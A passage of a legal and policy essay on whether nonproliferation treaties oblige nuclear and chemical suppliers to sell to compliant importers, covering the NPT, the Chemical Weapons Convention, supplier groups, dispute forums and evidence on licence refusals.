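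The mechanism is plausible for goods that suppliers are willing to sell to somebody. It explains why they would check the buyer of thiodiglycol, and perhaps why they would check the buyer of a reactor for longer. It does not explain why they would withhold a technology from buyers who would pass any check. The Americans refused to discuss gaseous diffusion with Japan because they considered the technology itself too close to a weapon, not because they suspected the Japanese of lying. Suppliers therefore have to defend restraint over enrichment and reprocessing as a limit on how many states can make weapons material at all, which is a much less comfortable argument to put to a state with a clean record.

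The importers reply that IAEA and OPCW inspections already provide this confidence. They add that a licensing system gives confidence only to the seller, because the buyer cannot see or answer the evidence against it.

### Who makes the decision

When importing states accuse the supplier groups of breaching a treaty, the members answer that each government, not the group, decides whether to allow a sale. The Australia Group drafted its guidelines to make this plain. They begin "The Government of xxx has, after careful consideration", and each government fills in its own name. The decision to transfer remains "the sole and sovereign judgment of the Government". Each government may also add conditions, apply the guidelines to goods that are not on the list, and restrict exports for other reasons of public policy consistent with its treaty obligations. In June 2026 the members repeated that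 they keep sovereign control over licensing and determine proliferation risks "for themselves".

The national controls of 1984 came before the Australia Group, which supports the suppliers' argument. If the group dissolved tomorrow, the licensing laws of its 42 member countries would remain in force. The dye works would still need a licence, and its suppliers' governments would probably come to differ over time on which chemicals require one. Importers would lose a published common list and gain nothing they could use. A government that believes it has been wronged can raise the matter with the state that refused the licence, which knows its reasons and can reverse the decision. The argument is even stronger under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Article IV addresses the parties individually and does not mention associations of them.

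The importers' best reply is that the members do more than exchange information. Under the no-undercut policy, they promise to consult one another before selling, which is a collective act even though each government signs its own licences. In the chemical field the importers can go further, because Article XI of the CWC also covers restrictions that one party maintains alone. If a refusal is incompatible with the Convention, the government that issued it cannot defend it by appealing to sovereignty, since it accepted the obligation as a sovereign state.

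## Does any treaty oblige a supplier to sell?

International law leaves a state free to choose its trading partners unless it has promised otherwise. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied that principle in 1986 when it ruled on Nicaragua's complaint about an American embargo. It found that the United States had no general duty to keep trading with Nicaragua, but that the embargo broke a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. An importing state that is refused centrifuge parts or thiodiglycol therefore has to show that a treaty obliges the supplier to sell and that the obligation covers the refused sale.

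### The rules for reading a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 contains the rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter gives the words their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also considers any later agreement among the parties about the meaning, and later practice that establishes such agreement. Article 32 allows drafting records as a supplement, to confirm a reading or to help when the text remains ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. The Convention was adopted after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States never ratified it, but courts apply these rules to all states as customary law.

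The ranking matters because the suppliers' best evidence comes from the drafting records, while the importers rely on documents that review conferences adopted later. Those documents would outrank the drafting records if they amounted to agreement among the parties on a treaty's meaning. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the General Assembly, concluded that a conference decision can have this effect if it expresses the parties' agreement in substance, even if it was adopted by consensus. A decision without general support carries much less weight. In a 2014 case about Japanese whaling, the ICJ declined to interpret the whaling convention in line with resolutions that Japan and others had not supported.

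The NPT review conference documents have consensus support, but they mostly do not settle what the treaty requires. One item in the 2010 action plan asks governments to respect each country's "choices and decisions", but it does not define "facilitate". Goodman suggests that these texts settle so little because language on rights can win consensus only if it quotes the treaty without elaborating on it.

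The clearest case of an agreed interpretation favours the suppliers. In 1995 the parties agreed, without a vote, on the longer formula, which ties the inalienable right to Article III, on safeguards, as well as to Articles I and II. Because importing states accepted this formula, they can hardly argue that a state in breach of its safeguards agreement keeps the full protection of the right. But the same decision also contained a rule on supply that the exporters later found inconvenient.

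On chemicals, the OPCW conference declared in 2011 that the "full, effective and non-discriminatory implementation" of Article XI is essential to the Convention's object and purpose, so a supplier cannot treat the article as secondary to the weapons ban. But the conference did not settle what makes a trade restriction "incompatible". The parties had agreed in 2005 to keep reviewing that clause, which suggests they had not agreed on what it meant.

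Read by these rules, the clauses give importing states the following:

| Clause | What it gives | Does it extend to a particular item? |
|---|---|---|
| NPT Article IV, paragraph 1 | A liberty to run a peaceful nuclear programme | No |
| NPT Article IV, paragraph 2 | A claim to co-operation in general | No, though a refusal of all co-operation could breach it |
| CWC Article XI, 2(a) | A liberty to make, acquire and transfer chemicals for permitted purposes | No |
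| CWC Article XI, 2(b) | A claim to co-operation in general | No, with the same qualification |
| CWC Article XI, 2(c) | A claim that other parties drop "incompatible" restrictions | Possibly, if the exporter has no reason to doubt the buyer |
| CWC Article XI, 2(e) | A claim that other parties review their trade rules | No |
| BWC Article X | A claim to co-operation in general | No |

The entries for the two paragraphs of Article IV and for item (c) are the disputed ones.

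### Enrichment at home

Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law, defends a broad reading of Article IV(1) in *Scope, Meaning and Juridical Implication of the NPT Article IV(1) Inalienable Right* (Arms Control Law, 2013). He relies on the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the ICJ's predecessor held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. Since no rule of international law prohibits enrichment in general, Joyner concludes that any state may enrich, and that a non-nuclear-weapon party need only refrain from making nuclear weapons and accept safeguards.

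The leading American critic of that reading is Christopher Ford, a State Department official under George W. Bush. In *NPT Article IV*, Ford (2005) told that year's review conference that the treaty is "silent" on whether compliant states have a right to the full fuel cycle. He took a firmer line in a 2009 essay on his own website, New Paradigms Forum, arguing that the right covers "nuclear energy" itself, that the drafters do not seem to have envisaged rights to particular technologies, and that governments should judge each technology by its proliferation risk. Henry Sokolski and Sharon Squassoni likewise found no right to make fuel in the treaty's text or negotiating record, according to Sokolski's *Actually, the NPT Doesn’t Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel*, published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. The US representative at the 2026 review conference, Christopher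 Yeaw, was blunter. On 29 April he called Iran's right to enrich "imaginary", according to the energy industry site Energy Central.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. The amendments that failed during the drafting would have guaranteed access to the fuel cycle, but rejecting them did not ban fuel-cycle activity. Goodman notes that American officials told other governments during the negotiations, and the US Senate in 1968, that the treaty did not prohibit enrichment under safeguards. Sokolski concedes that senior officials under both Bush and Barack Obama publicly accepted Iran's right, which he calls "the awkward bit", but he thinks they were wrong. They may have been, but the US government has taken both positions, so its statements are weak evidence for either.

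Article III supports Joyner on this point. It applies safeguards to "special fissionable material", which includes enriched uranium and plutonium, whether a non-nuclear-weapon state is producing, processing or using it. The drafters would have had little reason to provide for inspecting its production in those states if Article II already prohibited that production. The better view is that a party in good standing has a liberty to enrich.

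Joyner then goes much further. He classes peaceful nuclear energy among the fundamental rights of states, and argues that other states and international organisations must not seriously prejudice such rights. He describes this duty as *jus cogens*, the small class of rules, such as the ban on genocide, that no treaty can override. He therefore concludes that Security Council Resolution 1696, which in 2006 demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, had no legal effect. He also rejects the usual reply that obligations under the UN Charter prevail over other treaties, arguing that this rule settles conflicts between obligations, whereas Iran was asserting a right.

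State practice makes the *jus cogens* claim hard to accept. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich or reprocess, in return for nuclear co-operation. No state can consent to the breach of a *jus cogens* rule, so on Joyner's view the American demand for that promise would be legally suspect, but few governments have treated it that way. His distinction between rights and obligations also fits badly with the Lockerbie case of 1992. Libya claimed a right under an aviation treaty to try two bombing suspects itself, and the ICJ, in a preliminary ruling, declined to protect that right once the Security Council had ordered Libya to act. In a 2009 essay, Ford makes the more modest claim that the Council's resolutions had suspended whatever right Iran had but left the meaning of Article IV undecided for everyone else.

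None of this helps a buyer much. Joyner's post concerns only the first paragraph, and the duty it describes is a duty not to interfere. A state that is refused centrifuges is still as free to build them as it was before. An importing state could extend the argument by claiming that the liberty becomes worthless when every capable supplier refuses, and that the refusals prejudice it. That would turn a freedom into a duty to supply, and the first paragraph does not mention supply.

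### What "facilitate" requires

The second paragraph of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does put a duty on suppliers. In it, the parties "undertake to facilitate" the exchange of equipment, materials and information. The ICJ held in a 2007 judgment on the Genocide Convention that "undertake" expresses a binding promise.

Ford argued in 2005 that the words "fullest possible" acknowledge limits, and that Article IV does not compel a party to co-operate with any given state or to provide any particular form of help. The text and the drafting record support him on the form of help. A party that undertakes to facilitate trade has promised to make an honest effort, but not to deliver any particular item. On co-operation with a given state, he gives too much weight to "possible" and too little to "fullest". If a supplier may exclude a compliant state altogether, without a reason connected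 with the treaty, it is hard to say what the supplier has undertaken.

The Nicaraguan case suggests that an exporter might be in breach if it refused a party with a clean record everything from reactor fuel to hospital isotopes because of a quarrel over fishing rights. That would come close to the embargo the ICJ condemned, and the exporter could not point to any co-operation in its defence. But a supplier that withholds centrifuges while selling reactors and training radiologists can show that it facilitates a good deal of exchange. The United States told the 2005 conference that it had agreements permitting exports of reactors and fuel to 45 parties, and that its co-operation had supported medicine, agriculture and water management in more than a hundred countries.

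Most real disputes lie between those extremes, where the supplier's reason matters. Goodman describes a presumption that activities under safeguards are peaceful, which a state loses if it diverts material or works in secret. Ford gave the 2005 conference a list of warning signs that should make a supplier hesitate, including procurement through front companies, security too heavy for a civil plant, and a programme with "little coherence for peaceful purposes". A supplier that can point to one of these has a defensible ground for refusing, even if inspectors have not found a violation. If it can point to none and the item is ordinary, its position is weak. But no clause obliges it to state its reason, so a weak position is seldom exposed.

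Article I binds only the five nuclear-weapon states, so Germany and Japan cannot cite it to justify refusing a sale. They have to rely on Article III or on the conference texts about not assisting proliferation. If NSG members agree among themselves to withhold a technology, they cannot then argue that exchange was not "possible", because their own agreement prevented it. They would have to justify that agreement by the risk the technology poses.

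### The word "incompatible"

Item (c) of Article XI is the best candidate for a claim to a particular shipment, because it covers "any restrictions" between parties and a refused licence is a restriction. Rautenbach and Kumar, writing for the OPCW, summarise the clause as a requirement not to maintain restrictions that would impede trade in peaceful chemistry, leaving out the treaty's qualifier "incompatible". Their summary would put almost any licensing system in breach, but a paraphrase by two officials is not an agreement among the parties.

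Interpreters try to give each word of a treaty some effect, so the clause must prohibit some controls on peaceful trade and allow others. If it prohibited every control that impeded trade, the word "incompatible" would be unnecessary. If it allowed every control with a declared non-proliferation purpose, it would prohibit almost nothing, because an exporting government can always declare such a purpose.

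A licence requirement by itself is probably allowed, because asking buyers what the chemicals are for is an obvious way to meet the Article VI duty to "ensure" permitted use. A refusal is also allowed if the exporter has evidence that the dye works is a front, since the shipment would then breach Article I. The difficult case is a refusal made only because thiodiglycol *could* be diverted, when the exporter knows nothing against the buyer. The duty to "ensure" favours refusal, while the duty to facilitate favours sale, and an exporter who relied on the mere possibility of misuse could refuse every order. Item (c) seems to apply to this kind of refusal.

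In August 1992 the Australia Group promised to review its controls with the aim of removing them for compliant parties. Under Article 31, an instrument that some parties made in connection with a treaty's conclusion counts as context if the others accepted it as related to the treaty. Importing states can argue that they accepted the promise and that it shows the controls were meant to be temporary. A supplier can reply that the states that heard the promise knew the controls would still exist when the Convention took effect, and signed anyway. The promise is therefore evidence against permanent controls on compliant states, but also evidence that a common control list did not breach the Convention from the start.

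Later practice has not settled the matter. The group's members have controlled chemical exports to other parties since 1997, but practice counts toward interpreting a treaty only if it establishes that the parties as a whole agree, and the Non-Aligned parties have objected throughout. The text of Article XI therefore does not prohibit the group or its list, but it leaves open whether particular refusals breach the Convention. An importing state would do better to contest a single refusal where the facts favor it than to challenge the group itself.

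### India and "without discrimination"

The 2008 exemption for India looks like the clearest case of discrimination in the history of the suppliers' groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which then had 45 members, exempted India from its requirement of comprehensive safeguards although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Carnegie Endowment's *NSG Membership* (2011) describes the decision as damaging to the credibility of the non-proliferation regime. Ireland, Austria, New Zealand and others wanted tougher conditions, which India would not accept. Squassoni (2008) wrote that week that Washington was trying to give India many of the treaty's rights and none of its responsibilities.

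The exemption's defenders dispute the second half of that claim. The Heritage Foundation's *Enhancing India's Role in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* (2010) presents the deal as a way to give India rights and responsibilities "broadly equivalent" to those of treaty members without requiring it to sign. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and reaffirmed its moratorium on nuclear tests. But "broadly equivalent" is generous, because India kept eight reactors and its arsenal outside safeguards, which no non-nuclear-weapon party to the treaty may do.

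The exemption for India is obviously unfair, but it is consistent with one reading of the treaty. Article IV protects the right "of all the Parties" without discrimination, which naturally means that one party should not be treated worse than another. India is not a party, so favouring it does not discriminate between parties. Article III also permits sales to a state outside the treaty if safeguards cover the material concerned, and the exemption applied only to India's safeguarded civil facilities. The second paragraph of Article IV gives importing parties a slightly stronger argument, because it directs co-operation "especially" to non-nuclear-weapon parties. Even so, a sale to India does not breach that paragraph unless it comes at their expense.

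A stronger objection comes from the same 1995 decision that tied the right to Article III. In it, the parties declared that new supply arrangements should require, as a precondition, comprehensive safeguards and a legally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. India met neither condition, and nearly all the governments that approved its exemption had joined in the declaration. The word "should" makes the declaration a political commitment rather than a legal obligation, but a supplier that relies on the 1995 decision against Iran cannot consistently ignore it when dealing with India.

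Arka Biswas of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues that the NSG was never confined to the framework of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France took part in the group from its early years but did not join the treaty until 1992. This history is accurate and helps to explain the exemption, but it also weakens the group's usual defence. If the group's rules simply carry out the treaty, it is odd to waive them for a state that refused to sign it. If they are the exporters' independent policy, members can waive them for anyone but can't cite the treaty as their source. A 2017 Carnegie Endowment study found that powerful members increasingly sought to interpret the rules, or make exceptions, to suit national interests that others did not share.

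### The criteria of 2011

In February 2004 President Bush proposed that suppliers sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment only to compliant states that already had full-scale, working plants. Everyone else would get reliable fuel at a reasonable price. Ford assured the 2005 conference that compliant states would face "no real or imagined discrimination", and pointed out that more than 170 parties had already decided that the technologies were costly and unnecessary. But under the proposal, a state without such a plant by a certain date could never have qualified, however long it complied. That is discrimination in the ordinary sense of the word, even if other states had no interest in enrichment.

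The NSG eventually chose criteria instead. Under its guidelines of June 2011, a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, comply with it fully, have no open safeguards case at the IAEA, and follow the NSG's own guidelines. Any state can meet most of these conditions by its conduct, and they relate to the risk. They come clearly closer to "without discrimination" than the American plan did.

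The criteria still leave room for complaint. They require a buyer to have an Additional Protocol, with an exception for regional inspection arrangements. The exception suited Argentina and Brazil, group members that already ran enrichment plants but had not accepted the protocol. An outsider without such an arrangement had no part in writing the exception and cannot use it. A supplier may also weigh any other factor it considers relevant, so it can turn away a buyer that satisfies every criterion. MP-IDSA cites the scholar X. Zhang, who finds that advanced industrial countries may in practice enjoy a broader "inalienable right" than other non-nuclear-weapon states. The criteria reduce that difference on paper, but only suppliers decide whether a buyer has met them.

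The criteria also shut India out, since it is not a party to the treaty. An analyst quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn thought this would hurt India's image but have little practical effect, because India had not been seeking the technology and no NSG state had meant to sell it. According to the news agency Inter Press Service, the United States, Russia and France told India that they would stand by their existing commitments, and France added that the new rule did not undermine the principles of the 2008 exemption. The 2011 change therefore restored the advantage of treaty membership for a technology that the group's members hardly sell to anyone, and left India's access to reactors and fuel unchanged.

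### Who could rule on a refusal

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no court or permanent body that could impose any of these readings, which limits their effect. A review conference cannot find a supplier in breach if the supplier objects. The standard safeguards agreement has an arbitration procedure, but it covers disputes between a state and the IAEA over inspections, not refusals to sell.

The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Many exporters, including Japan, Germany and Canada, have made general declarations of acceptance, though often with reservations. The United States, Russia, China and France have no such declaration in force. In 2014 the Marshall Islands filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states over the treaty's other promise, disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and in 2016 the judges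 dismissed those three cases because the Marshall Islands had not made its complaint clear enough to each government beforehand. An importing state that wants to challenge a refused sale should therefore start by putting its legal claim to the supplier in writing.

The chemical treaty has better procedures for settling disputes. Under Article XIV of the CWC, parties to a dispute must consult and try to settle it by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. They may refer it to the ICJ if both agree. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can offer its help and recommend a time limit, and the annual Conference must consider disputes that a party raises. Either body may also ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion if the General Assembly authorises the request. The owner of the dye works has no standing in these procedures and would need its government to take up the case. A trade-law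 panel is a separate route and would apply the trade agreements, not Article XI.

The advisory opinion is the most promising of these options because it does not need the supplier's consent. The Conference tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails it can decide matters of substance by two-thirds of the members present and voting, as it did in 2021 when it suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15. It is less certain that the importing states could win a two-thirds vote against the Australia Group. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on peaceful uses passed by 105 votes to 53, one vote short of two-thirds.

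On nuclear trade, the Assembly could put a question directly to the ICJ, and by its own practice a simple majority is enough. Its 1994 request for an opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons passed with 78 votes in favour, and every Chinese resolution after the first has received more. No court or treaty body appears to have ruled on whether a supplier group's controls breach Article IV or Article XI, and the importing states do not seem to have asked one to. They may prefer not to ask, because a ruling that "facilitate" requires no particular sale would deprive them of an argument they have used for half a century. The suppliers also have reason to be wary, since the judges might decide that a government which refuses a compliant party must at least have a reason it is willing to state.

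## Have export controls kept peaceful users from technology?

An importing state needs an actual refusal before it can bring a challenge. Non-Aligned states argue as if compliant buyers regularly lose orders, while suppliers reply that this hardly ever happens. Licensing offices record each application and its outcome, so their data could settle much of the argument, but they publish very little of it.

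### What researchers have found

Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, found the effect of export controls on nuclear trade hard to isolate because so many other things affect that trade. They drew on treaty texts, governments' statements, NSG documents and earlier research. They did no case studies of their own and urged states or research institutes to carry some out. The European Union, whose member states all belong to the NSG, financed the paper, but the paper did not simply clear the group of hindering peaceful users.

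Maletta and colleagues cite four studies, published between 2012 and 2024, of why some national nuclear power programmes succeed and others stall, including one that covers 166 countries. They say this research mostly attributes the outcomes to domestic politics and economics, along with shocks such as reactor accidents, and tends not to highlight the NSG or national export controls. That helps the suppliers' case, since a government that abandons a reactor because it cannot raise the money never gets as far as export licensing. But the studies may not have tested for the effect of export controls. Power reactors are also the goods that suppliers compete hardest to sell, so the results are weak evidence about access to centrifuges, or about whether a university can buy a precision machine tool.

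Other research suggests that countries may benefit from adopting export controls. Officials in countries that had recently introduced them reported that their trade in high-technology goods then grew. Trade data also show that countries with such controls tend to import and export more of these goods, and some governments have used this finding in the UN debate. The correlation does not show whether the controls or the trade came first. A country that is already becoming a manufacturer has more reason to write export laws, and more foreign customers who ask for them. The data also concern the importing countries' own controls, so they would not show how suppliers treat those countries' orders.

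### The Secretary-General's report

In the First Committee's 2022 debate on peaceful uses, the Czech delegate, speaking for the European Union, cited the Secretary-General's report, which the Assembly had requested in a 2021 resolution. According to the United Nations summary, the delegate said the report "finds no evidence" that existing controls are "excessive or undue".

The Secretary-General's report, which the UN General Assembly published in June 2022, makes no finding on whether export controls were fair. The Secretariat wrote only a two-paragraph introduction explaining the request and the deadline. The rest of the 78 pages reproduce replies from 32 governments and the EU. The Secretary-General did not investigate the controls, so the lack of a finding that they were unfair is not evidence that they were fair.

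Several supplier states made the EU's point in their own replies. Germany wrote that there was "no factual evidence" of undue restrictions. Belgium said data showed that controls had a minimal effect on peaceful uses, but did not give the data. Australia, which chairs the Australia Group, went furthest, saying that no exports for peaceful purposes had "ever been denied as a result of an exporting State's collaboration" in a supplier group. This claim is very hard to disprove as worded, because each government issues its own refusals and hardly any would count as the result of collaboration.

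Importing states had more than four months to submit examples, but some of their replies contain little detail. Cambodia complained that certain countries had unreasonably disrupted the sharing of technology, Egypt objected to the secrecy of the supplier groups, and China listed abuses ranging from catch-all controls to visa refusals. None of the three identified an order that a supplier had turned down. Egypt's most specific complaint was that requests for IAEA help were growing faster than the agency's budget. Kenya, which buys nuclear technology but does not sell it, wrote mainly about national planning, regulation and co-ordination among African institutions, and said that export controls support both non-proliferation and peaceful co-operation.

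If refusals were common, one would expect governments to have cited some examples. The lack of examples is only modest evidence for the suppliers, because a factory that loses an order has no particular reason to tell its foreign ministry, and most members of the United Nations, including most that voted for the resolution, did not reply.

### How often governments refuse

The clearest figures come from the EU, whose member states refused 813 licences for dual-use items in 2022. The refused goods were worth 0.04 per cent of all the goods the EU exported to the rest of the world that year. Maletta and colleagues took both numbers from a European Commission document of January 2025.

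The 0.04 per cent looks tiny partly because the total includes cars, wine and everything else that needs no licence. EU goods exports came to roughly €2.6 trillion that year, so the refused orders were worth about €1 billion, or somewhat more than €1 million each on average. The figure is also not a refusal rate in the ordinary sense, which would be refusals divided by applications.

The EU's percentage also does not show how refusals fall on particular countries. Suppose firms in a small importing state place ten orders that need licences, and officials refuse four. The state would lose two-fifths of its controlled purchases, but the EU's percentage would not visibly change. The EU gives only total refusals for all dual-use goods, which include electronics and encryption as well as nuclear and chemical items, so nobody outside the licensing offices can tell how many of the 813 refusals concerned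 a reactor or a dye works.

The single-digit refusal rate that China disputed in its 2024 working paper is at least a percentage of applications, but even if it is correct, some buyers could face a very high rate.

The NSG neither collects nor publishes data on its members' licensing decisions, so there are no figures for nuclear goods. Its own account, which Argentina submitted to the IAEA in 2022, says that "few NPT parties have been refused items" on its lists and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. If this is right, it strongly supports the suppliers' case, because the Non-Aligned states also want strict rules for such programmes. The statement may have some basis, since members notify one another when they refuse a sale. But it doesn't give the number of parties that applied. If five parties had been refused, that would be a small share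 of the 190 parties but most of the applicants if only six had applied.

### Assistance and reactors

Suppliers often point to what importing states have received rather than what they have been refused. Goodman, the retired State Department official, reports that the IAEA's annual spending on assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. Most of the increase reflects higher prices, a larger world population and a larger membership. Goodman estimates that spending grew about 50 per cent more than these factors can explain, which works out to about 0.7 per cent a year over 56 years. Spending also outpaced the world economy by roughly half, but $156 million is still only about a million dollars for each country that the programme helps.

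Nuclear power has spread from six countries in 1968 to more than thirty today. Goodman credits most of this to agreements between governments and contracts between companies. The United States alone has 25 such agreements, which cover 49 countries.

Neither figure measures what suppliers refused. A state can receive a radiotherapy machine from the IAEA in the same year that an exporter turns down its order for a vacuum pump, and only the machine would appear in the assistance budget. The budget also depends on what donors choose to give, so in principle it could rise because exporters were refusing more and wanted to compensate.

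The number of countries with reactors is also a poor measure of access. It includes India and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so were promised nothing under it. It falls when a country such as Germany or Italy closes its plants for domestic reasons. It also leaves out enrichment and reprocessing, which suppliers openly restrict and which have always drawn the strongest complaints from Non-Aligned countries. To show that controls had kept no country from acquiring reactors, one would need to know how many countries would have had them without the controls.

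Goodman concludes that there is "little empirical evidence" that controls infringe importing states' rights, citing an earlier article of his own. This fairly describes the published record, but it does not show that infringements are rare, because the people with the evidence have not published it.

### Losses that no refusal records

Even if governments published licence statistics in full, they would miss several kinds of harm, the simplest of which is delay. If officials take eight months to approve a shipment of thiodiglycol, a dye works may lose its season's orders, but the statistics will show an approval. European importers of Chinese critical minerals have complained of similar delays.

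Some buyers never apply. The NSG has published the conditions that a buyer of enrichment technology must meet, so a state that fails them has no reason to ask. Its engineers will plan without the technology or drop the project. A clear and strict rule therefore produces few refusals, and a supplier is wrong to cite the low number as proof of generosity. A small laboratory may also give up because the paperwork for one instrument would take more staff time than the instrument justifies. No estimate of these lost orders seems to exist, and one would be very hard to make.

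Cautious firms may also refuse more than the law requires, and the orders they decline never reach a licensing office. In its reply to the Secretary-General, Belarus said that governments also put political and economic pressure on potential exporters not to supply countries under sanctions. Suppliers argue that licensing makes firms less nervous, which may well be true of firms that apply for licences, but the argument leaves out firms that find it easier not to apply.

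Suppliers have sometimes admitted that controls can block legitimate buyers. In 2004 France, an NSG member, suggested reviewing the balance of the group's rules to avoid "unduly stringent" treatment of non-sensitive equipment. Australia argued in its 2022 reply that sharing information within the Australia Group is crucial to avoiding "erroneous refusals" of peaceful exports, and that without it officials would become more cautious and refuse more sales unnecessarily. Australia was defending the group, but it also accepted that officials turn away innocent buyers when they lack information. Licensing offices always lack some information, even when suppliers share what they know.

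### Cuba's orders for vaccine production

Cuban scientists were developing COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. In its reply, printed in the same UN General Assembly report, Cuba says that the German companies Sartorius and Merck, the laboratory supplier Cytiva and other regular suppliers stopped their shipments that year because the United States had tightened its embargo. Cuba says it could not obtain 32 pieces of equipment and supplies for making the candidate vaccines or completing their clinical trials, including purification equipment, filtration tanks, reagents, potassium chloride solution and the preservative thimerosal.

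Some large filtration equipment is on the Australia Group's control list because it can also be used in a biological weapons programme, but potassium chloride and thimerosal are not on the list. No non-proliferation rule would have stopped a firm from selling these two chemicals, which supports Cuba's view that the embargo was responsible. Cuba does not report that any European government refused a licence, and since 1996 an EU regulation has forbidden European companies to comply with the main American embargo laws against Cuba. If Cuba's account is accurate, the German firms made the decision themselves, probably to protect their much larger business in the United States.

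This account comes only from Cuba, which has campaigned against the embargo for decades, and it does not include the companies' side. Vaccine makers worldwide were also competing for filters and reagents in 2020, so some of the shortage might have occurred without any embargo. Cuba puts the damage to its health sector at $198.3 million between April and December 2020, but does not explain the calculation. The losses did not prevent Cuba from authorising its own vaccine, Abdala, in July 2021, so the case is one of delay and extra cost.

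Cuba makes a similar complaint about nuclear equipment. It says the IAEA has increasing trouble buying scientific equipment for projects it has approved in Cuba, because the American embargo stops American companies, and companies with American capital, from selling it. The agency has to buy from further away, which makes the projects more expensive. Cuba calls this a blatant violation of the second paragraph of Article IV. Its case is stronger than most because the embargo has no connection with proliferation, and because Cuba has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, which meets even the stricter inspection standard that some exporters want. The United States could still reply that it facilitates a great deal of exchange overall and pays for much of the IAEA's work.

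### Sanctions and supplier groups

Cuba's experience is not evidence against the Australia Group or the NSG. Cuba blames one government's sanctions, and SIPRI reports that this pattern is common. Recent analyses of technology transfers found that supplier restrictions were one factor among many, and that sanctions often mattered more than export controls. SIPRI gives no figures for the comparison, but sanctions can restrict more trade because they can also cover goods on no control list, the bank that handles the payment and the ship that carries the cargo. Cuba also says that its access to foreign technology with more than 10 per cent American content is limited, so a German instrument with enough American parts becomes hard for it to buy in Germany.

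The American embargo on Cuba rests on American law alone, unlike the sanctions the Security Council imposed on Iran. The Council has acknowledged that even its own binding sanctions can block legitimate supplies. In Resolution 2664, adopted in December 2022, it created humanitarian exemptions from the asset freezes in UN sanctions, but these do not apply to national embargoes.

Importing states weaken their case by treating sanctions and supplier groups as one grievance. Iran's delegate did so in the 2022 debate, when he moved from export control groups to American "unilateral coercive measures" in consecutive sentences. If SIPRI is right, disbanding the supplier groups would leave sanctions, the larger obstacle, in place. Suppliers benefit from the confusion because they can dismiss evidence of harm by pointing out that sanctions caused it, although a laboratory goes without reagents whichever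 rule is responsible.

### Who holds the missing evidence

National licensing offices hold the most useful records. For each application, they record the item, the destination, the dates of application and decision, and the reason for any refusal. If they published these by country and category, without the names of firms, anyone could calculate refusal rates and waiting times for treaty parties with clean inspection records. The EU has published more detail on the categories and destinations of its exports since January 2025, but it still does not break down refusals by type of goods. NSG members already send one another refusal notices, and could publish how many of these concerned parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty with full safeguards.

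Licensing offices don't know about orders that firms declined or buyers abandoned. Only the firms and buyers could report those, probably in a survey, which importing governments could run without any supplier's permission. In its 2022 reply, China proposed that states voluntarily report their "needs and difficulties" to the Secretary-General, which would provide evidence from importers. Maletta and colleagues recommended that suppliers share more information about how their controls work in practice, which would provide evidence from suppliers.

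Even with complete records, it would be hard to show that controls kept a peaceful user from technology, because that depends on what the buyer would have done with it, and the exporter's reasons for doubt may be secret. Refusals that a government later reversed would help, as would cases where the buyer obtained the same item elsewhere and inspectors then saw it in civil use.

The IAEA's procurement records avoid much of this problem. The agency has already approved the projects and their equipment, so the peaceful purpose is seldom in doubt, and it has the order and delivery dates. Researchers could compare delivery times for controlled and ordinary equipment, and for sanctioned and unsanctioned countries. If controlled items reached compliant countries about as quickly as ordinary ones, the importers' complaint about supplier groups would be much weaker, at least for the kind of equipment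 the agency buys. The records would not cover centrifuges, which the agency does not supply, and the agency would probably need its members' agreement to release them.

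## Attempts to make access enforceable

When a nuclear or chemical order is blocked, a court can order a remedy for the importing state only if the supplier has accepted the court's jurisdiction. Governments have tried to create stronger guarantees of access through four other arrangements. In 1982 they added a duty to transfer technology to the law of the sea. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) forbid most export restrictions and let members bring cases against one another. The IAEA keeps a reserve of uranium for countries whose fuel supply fails. Under the pandemic agreement of 2025, the World Health Organization (WHO) would receive a share of vaccines and medicines to distribute.

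| | Right | Holder | Who decides | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea Convention (1982) | To obtain a seabed miner's technology on fair commercial terms | The Enterprise, an international mining body, and some developing states | A tribunal, with arbitrators on price | A fine, or suspension or loss of the mining contract | Governments removed the duty in 1994, before anyone had used it |
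| WTO rules | To be free of most export bans and quotas | Any member government | A panel, then an appeal body that stopped working in 2019 | Removal of the restriction, or authorised retaliation | China lifted limits on raw materials and rare earths; its own complaint about chips is pending |
| IAEA fuel bank | To buy low-enriched uranium if other supply fails | IAEA members with a clean safeguards record | The IAEA's Director General | Delivery from the stock | No known use |
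| Pandemic agreement (2025) | A share of vaccines, medicines and tests | WHO, on behalf of countries in need | Not settled | Contracts with manufacturers, terms not settled | Not yet open for signature |

### Technology from seabed miners

In the 1970s several Western consortia were developing machines to lift manganese nodules, lumps of ore that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt, from the deep ocean floor. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind. It created the International Seabed Authority to award mining contracts there and provided for the Enterprise, a mining operator belonging to the Authority. Thirteen Latin American and Caribbean countries had proposed such an operator in 1971, according to the Authority's *Legislative History of the “Enterprise” under the United Nations Convention*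 (2002).

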